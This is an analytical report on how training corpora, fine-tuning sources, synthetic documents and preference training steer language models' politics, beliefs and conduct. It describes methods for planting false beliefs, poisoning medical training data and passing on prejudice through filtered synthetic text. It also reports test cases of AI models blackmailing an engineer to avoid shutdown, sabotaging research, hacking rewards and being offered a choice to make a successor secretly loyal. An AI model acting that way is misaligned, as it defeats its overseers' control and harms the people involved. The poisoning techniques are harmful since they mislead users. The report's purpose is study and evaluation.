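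The corpora also resemble one another so closely that a model will match those it has never seen. If a model correlates with corpus A at r₁, and A correlates with corpus B at r₂, the model's correlation with B can't be lower than

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The base version of Olmo 3 correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.956. Olmo 3 must therefore correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.76 or more, even though it was not trained on RefinedWeb. So a high correlation in the table can't show that a model got its stances from its own corpus.

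In an earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty. They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They then searched five corpora for documents on each case and had a language model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. The answers of two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. At best, the corpus accounts for about 40% of the variation in those models' answers. The answers of six of the eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, correlated significantly with three of the corpora, whether or not the models had trained on them.

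Xu's figures are probably the better guide to how closely a model follows its data on particular disputes, because 32 narrow questions are harder to match than eight broad ones. Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation with the post-training data, but Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with theirs, perhaps because post-training sets contain too little about individual court cases to measure.

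Ceron and colleagues say themselves that their correlations are "associative rather than causal". Changing the data would not necessarily change the model in proportion.

### Does ordinary curation change the direction?

The similarity between training corpora makes it harder to attribute a chatbot's politics to its developer's filters. Separate teams trained Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia and made different choices about data. The Pile mixes web pages with books, academic papers and other collections, RefinedWeb is a filtered selection of Common Crawl, and Dolma 3 went through the long series of filters and reweightings described by Ettinger and colleagues. Yet the stance scores of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlate at 0.96 on average, with no pair below 0.93, and all four corpora lean the same way on each of the eight issues.

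Curation changed how strongly the corpora leaned. The Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from the two Olmo corpora on foreign policy and free-market economics. Left-leaning texts made up 72% of the documents that took a side in The Pile and 62% in Dolmino 3. That difference would matter for a model that reproduces these proportions, but left-leaning texts are the majority in both corpora.

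This finding is limited because none of the four corpora is the raw web. If all trainers introduce the same slant through shared habits, such as keeping only English text or favouring edited prose, it would not show up as a difference between the corpora. Also, as far as anyone knows, none of these trainers was trying to change the politics of a corpus. The evidence suggests that ordinary filtering does not change the direction of a corpus's political leaning, but it does not cover trainers who pick sources for their politics.

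### Swapping one encyclopedia for another

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, directly tested how the choice of training text affects a model's political leaning. They took two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one copy of each on Wikipedia and another on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its own language model. They used identical settings for both copies and trained them on articles about the same 52,304 political subjects.

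The team measured receptiveness, meaning how often a model accepts a user's argument. A simulated user argues with the model for five turns about a proposition from the Political Compass, an online test of 62 political statements. Other language models then judge whether the model's last reply challenges the user's argument, accepts it with reservations, accepts it outright or takes it further. Only the last two count as acceptance. People who labelled 100 replies largely agreed with these judgments.

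The design separates a user's politics from the position the user defends by having every type of user argue both sides of every proposition. For example, a left-wing user may oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user may oppose it because it extends the power of the state. If the model accepts the left-wing user's case more often, the reason can't be that it agrees with the conclusion.

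Before any retraining, both models favoured left-wing users. The table shows the gap in acceptance between left-wing and right-wing users, in percentage points, adjusted for factors such as the user's apparent expertise.

| Model | No further training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

The gap differed between the Wikipedia and Grokipedia copies by 14.4 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger. Both differences are far larger than chance variation between propositions would produce. This is good evidence that the choice of source can cause a political difference in how a model treats people.

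Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap. In the larger model, it accounts for 5.7 of the 14.2 points by which the Grokipedia copy differs from the original, so some of the change must come from further training on encyclopedia articles in general. Without the Wikipedia copy, an observer would have attributed the whole change to Grokipedia.

It is safer to conclude that Grokipedia removed the smaller model's lean than that it reversed it. Elbouanani and colleagues write that the lean reversed, and the unadjusted rates support this, most clearly for radical right users. But the adjusted gap between ordinary left-wing and right-wing users is −1.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

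The larger model's result needs more caution. The uncertainty interval around its gap is about half as wide after retraining on Grokipedia as after retraining on Wikipedia. That could happen if the model had begun to reject or accept nearly everybody's arguments, because two rates that are both close to 0% or both close to 100% can't differ by much. The paper gives the retrained models' results only as differences between groups or relative to an average, so readers can't rule this out. It also reports a single random seed for all runs, and its intervals cover variation between propositions but would miss variation between training runs.

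A model with a gap of zero treats left-wing and right-wing users alike, but it could still favour one set of conclusions. Across the main experiments, which used models without this retraining, 68.4% of final replies accepted arguments for progressive positions and 26.7% accepted arguments for conservative ones.

### How the two encyclopedias differ

The effect is surprisingly large for two sources with fairly similar political leanings. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier work which found that both mostly frame subjects from the left, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right. However, the differences are greatest in political and controversial articles, which are the ones Elbouanani's team used.

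*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of more than a thousand American politicians. On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans are further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats are in about the same place. For example, both encyclopedias report that a governor signed a law banning abortion once a heartbeat is detected, but Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that estimates the probability that an author supports conservatives gave Wikipedia's sentence a value near 0 and Grokipedia's a value near 1.

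Both sentences may be true. The slant comes from what the writer adds, so fact-checking a corpus would not remove it. The example also shows that a classifier's score can easily exaggerate slant, because four or five words moved it from one end of the scale to the other.

Swapping Wikipedia for Grokipedia changes more than the political slant of the training text. According to early studies that the same paper reviews, Grokipedia's articles are longer, and a language model wrote them, whereas many people write and edit Wikipedia's. Elbouanani's experiment can't separate the effect of conservative framing from that of machine-written style, although a change in style alone would probably affect left-wing and right-wing users about equally.

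### Why fine-tuning is not pretraining

The fine-tuning used about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger. It adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is roughly 36,000 times as large as the smaller model's fine-tuning set. A developer who put Grokipedia's political articles into such a mix would be adding them to millions of other documents on the same subjects, whereas in the experiment the models were trained on the articles last, with no other documents mixed in.

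This swap would therefore probably have a much smaller effect in pretraining. Wikipedia is also a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. But fine-tuning on one encyclopedia can't show what happens when a viewpoint is scarce from the start. Testing that directly would require training two models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their political sources. None of the source-swap experiments here did that, presumably because of the cost.

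### Earlier experiments and smaller effects

The source swap goes back to *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). They continued the pretraining of two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size: three of news (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) and three of Reddit discussions (left-wing, non-political and right-wing). They first removed hateful posts because they wanted to test the effect of respectable text.

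The models mostly moved in the expected direction on the Political Compass, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10. In the largest shift, left-wing Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. On average, though, Reddit posts changed that score by 1.60 points and news by 0.64, and Feng and colleagues call most of the shifts "relatively small". When they tried to produce an extreme model with more partisan text and more passes through it, the scores did not approach either end of the scale.

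The measurement may have been part of the problem. GPT-2 often didn't answer the question. When the team asked it whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, it produced a remark about women entrepreneurs. A second program then had to determine whether replies like this expressed agreement.

The team avoided the problem in a further test by fine-tuning each retrained RoBERTa model to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their accuracy varied with the group discussed. The model trained on left-wing news correctly classified 90.2% of examples about gay and transgender people and 87.8% of those about Christians, compared with 88.9% and 89.6% for the model trained on right-wing news. When the task was to detect misinformation, the models were stricter with outlets from the other political side. The differences of one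 or two points in hate speech detection are small, but a moderation system applies them to every post it checks, and asking the model for its opinions would not reveal them.

In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained two larger chatbots, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on political posts. The right-wing posts came from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, and the left-wing posts from Democratic groups on Reddit. Training on the posts as plain text had little effect on the chatbots' political leaning. The team then had a bigger model write an instruction that each post could answer, which produced about 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing pairs. Training on these pairs clearly moved the chatbots in the intended direction.

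For the last version, the bigger model wrote two opposing answers to each instruction, and training raised the probability of one relative to the other. In the right-wing set, the preferred answer to a question about reliable sources named Fox News and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, while the rejected answer named the *New York Times* and the BBC. Training on 2,300 to 2,800 such examples, with a single graphics processor, was enough to shift the models.

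However, the training controlled the models' political leaning only crudely. A Mistral model trained on the left-wing pairs described itself as a libertarian who believed the government should be subject to the law. The evaluation was also limited, since one of the two measures used five questions, and the published list repeats one question.

In *PoliTune*, a language model with partisan instructions wrote many of the answers, so the study did more than swap the sources of the training text. The same is true of *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 7 million tokens for each side. Both sets included synthetic answers, along with text from *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker* and left-wing books for the left-wing model, and from *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and right-wing books for the right-wing model. The two models moved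 in opposite directions on all the political tests, but the experiment can't separate the influence of the magazines from that of the synthetic answers.

Plain posts barely moved the chatbots in *PoliTune*, which seems to conflict with the finding that plain encyclopedia articles moved Qwen3 considerably. The amount of text probably explains much of the difference, since a few thousand social media posts contain far fewer tokens than the 165 million in the encyclopedia articles. The studies also measured different things. The Political Compass measures the views a model states, and the model's developer may have trained it to answer such questions in a fixed way, whereas a five-turn debate shows how the model treats somebody else's argument.

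The format of training texts seems to matter as much as their leaning. A few thousand examples written as answers can give a model a political leaning that a much larger amount of plain text may not. Ceron's sample of Olmo 3's preference data contained 5,146 documents that took a side, about twice as many as Agiza and colleagues used in either direction. However, Olmo 3's were scattered among more than 200,000 others, and no one has reported that they served a political purpose.

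### Does the lean come from pretraining?

If a few thousand answers can shift a model's political leaning, post-training alone might explain why most chatbots give left-leaning answers. Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and nearly all the tests placed them left of centre. Five base models scored close to the centre, but Rozado rightly treats this result as inconclusive. Of their responses, 42% were unusable, and a human reader agreed with the automatic scoring of the usable ones only 56% of the time. Random answers also score near the centre, so the result doesn't rule out pretraining as a source of the leaning.

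Ceron and colleagues asked each question far more often, which makes a faint tendency easier to detect. They found that the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished chatbot, but less strongly. This suggests that the lean starts in pretraining and that post-training strengthens it. This evidence comes from one model family, though, because only Olmo 3 had published data for every stage.

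Post-training can also hide a political leaning without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a base model with its post-trained version by shifting both models' internal activations in directions associated with partisan views on particular policies. An internal measure of partisanship moved by the same amount in both. The base model's text became partisan, but the post-trained model kept writing balanced answers. The partisan structure remained in the post-trained model but no longer affected its answers.

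## Can invented or disguised texts plant false beliefs and attitudes?

If too few documents support a claim, a trainer can have a language model write thousands more. Elon Musk has announced a plan to have xAI's model Grok rewrite its entire training corpus. Published experiments are far smaller. Researchers have planted single false claims, passed on a prejudice through texts that never mention its targets, and used invented stories to make a model behave better.

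### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Researchers at Anthropic developed synthetic document fine-tuning, a method for teaching a claim to a chatbot that has already been trained. The trainer describes a world in which the claim is true. A language model then uses this description to write many varied documents that treat the claim as settled, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The trainer mixes these with ordinary web pages and trains the chatbot to predict the text, as in pretraining.

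In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. They usually planted one claim at a time, by training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. Some claims were minor inventions about recent news, and others contradicted basic science. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

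A model that had only memorised a false claim would repeat it when asked but not use it in other tasks. The team therefore set tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The retrained models mostly used the false claim in these tasks. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

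The claims also persisted when challenged directly. Telling the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense barely changed their answers. When a second chatbot argued against each claim for four turns, the retrained models often defended it with details from the invented documents. When the researchers put a claim in the system prompt instead, the model used it in its work but often abandoned it when challenged this way. Longer reasoning didn't correct the claims either. A retrained Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still answered 450°F.

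The method was least reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It applied this false law to physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Different questions can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether such a model "believes" the claim.

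Slocum's team also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classed the planted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of the planted claims. It missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The planted claims hardest to distinguish from real knowledge were therefore plausible falsehoods about recent news, which a propagandist would most want to plant.

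These were isolated facts, and Slocum and colleagues say they didn't test whole belief systems or values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* gives some evidence about those. It found that when models were trained on liberal or conservative conversations, the ideological shift faded as questions moved further from politics, but still affected how the models did other tasks.

### Side effects and a cheaper version

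Planting one false claim in a model can also damage its other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked retrained versions of Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about a single false claim had lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, including some that had not appeared in training. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within normal variation.

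The same paper describes a way to avoid retraining for each new claim. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on documents covering up to 10,000 false claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about. The model learned to accept whatever claim appeared in that position, including claims that weren't in its training documents. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated such a new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% before training to 86% after. When challenged, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than models trained with Slocum's method did.

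The purpose was safety testing, where researchers may want a model to accept as true, for example, that nobody is testing it. But a developer with such a model could in principle change what it accepts as true by editing the system prompt.

### One token in 100,000

Half the training text in Slocum's experiment supported the false claim. In pretraining, a far smaller share can have an effect, as Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they simulated an outsider's attack by making 0.001% of a model's training data medical misinformation. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them, while scores on standard language tests did not change. A second review, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, confirms that the 0.001% is a share of training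 tokens.

In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, or about 59,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. The share of text on the targeted subject that is false matters more than this total. Suppose one token in 10,000 is about vaccines, and somebody replaces 0.001% of the corpus with false text, all of it in those passages. A tenth of the training text about vaccines would then be false. This would hardly affect scores on a general test, because few, if any, of its questions would be about vaccines.

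An increase of 4.8% is modest, and it comes from prompts written to provoke harm, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient would get dangerous advice. The experiment shows that a good score on general tests is weak evidence that the training data is clean.

### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

All these documents state the false claim somewhere, so a patient reader could find it. But Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a preference for something from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

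*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, in its system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) adds that program code and written-out reasoning also carried traits, and that the filter had removed 23% to 38% of the number lists.

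According to research summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teacher's prompt acts like a fixed shift in its activations. That shift slightly changes which digits the teacher picks, and the student learns a similar shift to predict them. The signal is mainly in the rare positions where a teacher with another favourite animal would have chosen a different digit. The teacher and student must share a base model, presumably because a different base model would need a different shift to produce the same digits.

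*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also raises a doubt about what the student learns. Most experiments use teachers with a preference for something. A student that names owls may have acquired a preference for owls, or the concept of an owl may come up more readily.

Nief and colleagues dispute how much the effect matters. Most of the experiments on open models used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. In their tests, the effect was strongest when the number of added parameters was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student, trained and tested with Qwen's usual system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure was 19.9% with a prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT and 12.9%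 with no system prompt.

By contrast, *The Balloon Effect* (2026) trained all the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and still measured a transfer of preferences. The two studies used different models and settings, so the effect probably doesn't require LoRA, but it is easy to lose. When it does occur, it can last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, each student became the teacher of the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly from one student to the next.

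### Prejudice carried by stories and code

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether prejudice against a group of people can pass from a teacher model to a student in the same way as a harmless fondness for wolves, using text that a trainer might plausibly collect. They weakened a teacher model's safety training, gave it a stereotype as a system prompt, and had it write stories, program code and solutions to mathematical problems. They removed every text that mentioned the targeted group, using a keyword list and then a language model that looked for indirect references. They then fine-tuned student models on the remaining texts, with at most 3,700 examples in the case of stories.

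To measure bias, the team used questions that give too little information to answer, such as who probably planted a bomb, with several groups and "unknown" as the options. The only correct answer is "unknown". The score is

bias = b × (1 − accuracy) × 100,

where b measures how strongly the model's choices favour the stereotype. If b is 0.5 and the model correctly answers "unknown" 60% of the time, the score is 20. The table shows the average rise in the score over four stereotypes.

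| Student | After stories | After code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

Mathematical solutions had no meaningful effect. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the writer's limited freedom. A story can go in any direction, but a correct solution leaves few choices that could carry a signal. This explanation also fits the number lists, where the teacher could pick any digits.

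The figures in the table are somewhat inflated because each underlying result is the highest score reached at any point in training. At a fixed point, the Llama average for stories was 21.6, which is still large. The effect was also specific, since at that same point Llama's score for bias against Muslims had risen by 31.7 while the average for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0. The share of free-form answers about poor people that another model classified as biased rose from 18.8% to about 80%.

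Three further results suggest that the threat is limited. When a teacher with intact safety training wrote the texts, bias in the students fell. When the teacher came from a different model family, Mistral's average rise in bias shrank from 19.3 to 6.6, and OLMo became slightly less biased. Favourable stereotypes, such as the idea that poor people are diligent, moved the answers by less than five percentage points. Cho and colleagues infer that this kind of training mostly amplifies associations the model learned in pretraining, which would make it better at strengthening existing prejudices than at creating new ones.

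The paper also reports that ordinary benchmarks would miss the change because scores fell by at most 0.12 percentage points, but that claim needs checking. One of the benchmarks, a coding test called MBPP, has fewer than 1,000 problems, so one answer changes a model's score by more than 0.1 points. The reported changes on it are only 0.03 to 0.05. Either these are averages over several models, or the paper has given fractions as percentage points and the largest loss is actually 12 points, which a developer would notice.

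### Narrow bad examples and broad bad behaviour

Training a model on one kind of bad answer can change its behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for program code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions, such as expressing a wish to harm people or encouraging crimes.

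Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, all with the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehavior than absurd advice, and good advice in the same fields caused none. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples, also made it misbehave.

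The team traced the change to a few directions in the model's activations. The most influential one is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Pushing an unmodified GPT-4o along this direction made it give malicious answers, and pushing a misaligned model the other way suppressed them. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns some malicious characters in pretraining, and making one of them more prominent is an efficient way to predict bad advice. That character then also influences the model's answers on subjects other than cars.

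In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of open questions, compared with less than 0.5% for models trained on sound advice. The team then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the same directions, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from them did. The format of the text mattered as well as its content, as with the political posts in *PoliTune*.

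In Wang's experiments, mild misalignment appeared only when bad answers made up about 25% of the training set for health advice, and 75% for code. The effect is easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%.

A trainer who wants a model to lie about one subject therefore risks making it behave worse in general, which could expose the attempt. The risk may depend on how thoroughly the training replaces the truth with the falsehood. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared models that all asserted a planted falsehood and measured how strongly each still represented the truth internally. The most misaligned models were those that still represented the truth most strongly, and the least misaligned were those in which the falsehood had fully replaced it. A model trained only to recite a false claim may start to misbehave,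 while one trained on a convincing set of invented documents may seem well behaved.

### Using invented documents to improve conduct

The web contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether such texts make a model behave worse, and whether stories about well-behaved AI would help. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they filtered out most of that material. For two others, they added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

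Each question in the test put the model in the position of an AI assistant and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's aims instead of the developers'. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
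|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The team had written about 2,800 synthetic documents around each of the questions from articles, so the fall from 45% to 9% is partly due to training on material that matched the test. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is more impressive because those questions had no matching documents. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. The result shows that the effect carries over to new scenarios, but not whether it carries over to real work.

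Much of the gain remained after post-training. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The average score on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points, but the team trained each model only once and can't tell how much of that drop is chance. The documents didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

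Anthropic has used this approach on commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company responded when Claude 4 models in fictional test scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Across three tests, for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also gave the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

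Conversations of a very different kind did better still. In these, the user faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced the rate of misconduct to about 1%. It took 85 million tokens of conversations that resembled the tests to match that. The wording of the answers mattered a lot. When the team left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

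In a further experiment, the closest parallel to the planted claims, the team trained a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories were about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training by reward. The retrained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests that they had learned some of the material as facts about Claude without fully acting on it. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out misconduct in situations their tests don't cover.

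### Why the same method works in both directions

The training loss does not depend on whether a document is true or kind. Training on a synthetic textbook that gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes therefore makes a model more likely to give that temperature when it writes about baking. Likewise, training on a story in which an AI system accepts being shut down makes that behaviour more likely whenever the model continues a text about an AI system, including a chatbot's own replies.

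In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits loopholes to earn rewards but contained no examples of it doing so. The models then exploited loopholes more or less often depending on what the documents said, though the team calls the work preliminary. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different synthetic documents about how they should behave, then on identical example answers. The two models learned different values, and the example answers alone could not explain the difference.

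The one real difference between the two uses is that training can make a claim about the model more accurate. A document saying that Claude doesn't blackmail people may be inaccurate when Claude first reads it, but training on it makes Claude less likely to blackmail anyone. A false claim about baking stays false however many documents repeat it, and the model misleads anyone who relies on it. But a developer could also use self-fulfilling documents to make a model loyal to a party or a government. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use such techniques to instil their own values. They argue that there are simpler ways to make a model misbehave on purpose, and that their documents about misbehaving AI had a much smaller effect than their documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, the model trained on the bad examples even behaved better than the one trained on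 unfiltered data. But those examples were spread over the whole of training. When the team added them near the end, the harm was larger and survived post-training.

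## How does human selection of outputs steer a model?

Planting a belief takes thousands of documents that somebody has to write. A trainer can also steer a model with its own answers, by having people choose between them and training the model to write more like the ones they prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives developers a good reason to do this, using the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that copies the proportions in its corpus might assert the misconception in half of its answers about it, but a useful chatbot should know that the misconception exists and never assert it.

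### From a rater's choice to a changed model

Preference data usually comes from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater compares them. These comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

The trainer then assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the scores of two answers determine how often raters prefer one to the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B:

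P(raters prefer A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Raters prefer output A 50% of the time when the two scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2.

The trainer estimates the scores with a reward model, which is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

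In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. If this goes too far, the model produces text unlike anything the raters judged, for which the scores mean little. The trainer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. The best possible result under this penalty is

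π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y an answer, π₀ the starting model's probability and π the new one. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β means a weak penalty and a large change. The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, but it aims at the same optimum.

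### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

Suppose a question has two kinds of answer, A and B. The starting model gives them equally often, and raters prefer A in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, which raises A's share of answers from 50% to about 98%.

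The table shows A's share after training for other penalties and starting points, with the raters' preference fixed at 60%.

| β | Odds multiplied by | A starts at 2% | A starts at 50% | A starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3% | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4% | 69% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 54% | 98% | 99.8% |

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a weak penalty for departing from the starting model, an answer that the starting model gave one time in fifty becomes the most common reply, even though only six in ten raters preferred it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the trained model can't be relied on to match the raters' split unless β, the strength of the penalty, is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. With no penalty, a 51% preference would be enough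 to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

The 98% figure depends on several assumptions, most importantly that training reaches the optimum. Real training approaches it in small steps and often stops early. Xiao and colleagues believe, from public statements, that OpenAI has used early stopping to limit this problem, but they note that stopping early doesn't change the optimum. The value of β matters only in relation to the size of the rewards, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

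The example also gives every answer of kind A the same reward. Real answers differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as in the side they take, and the reward model's score reflects all of these. If answers of kind A also tend to be longer and raters like length, A will gain more than it would from its politics alone. If answers of kind A tend to be worse written, A may lose.

Finally, the formula treats a 60–40 split as one population with a mild preference. The votes would look the same if 60% of raters strongly preferred A and 40% just as strongly preferred B. In that case, training would nearly eliminate the minority's answer. Disagreement on this scale is normal. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early projects, even with trained raters.

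They also tried to fix the problem by replacing the drift penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory makes the model reproduce the raters' split exactly. The first version made a 1.3-billion-parameter model produce near-gibberish, because the bonus also rewarded meaningless text. A second version applied the bonus only to text that was reasonably probable under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

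### Whose votes, and under what instructions

Because training can turn a small majority preference into near-unanimity in the model's outputs, the choice of raters matters a great deal. Suppose one group of raters prefers A in 80% of comparisons and another group in 40%. An equal mix gives the 60% preference in the example, and with β = 0.1, the trained model produces A 98% of the time. If the second group supplies three-quarters of the ratings, the overall preference is evenly split and A stays at 50%. If it supplies all of them, A falls to 2%.

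A trainer can produce the same swing by keeping the raters and changing their guidelines. An instruction that reverses one judgment in five, always in the same direction, turns 60% into 40%. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues observe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) that raters often work from a developer's narrow definition of a good answer. Guidelines can be openly political, like xAI's instructions to its tutors, which the next section covers.

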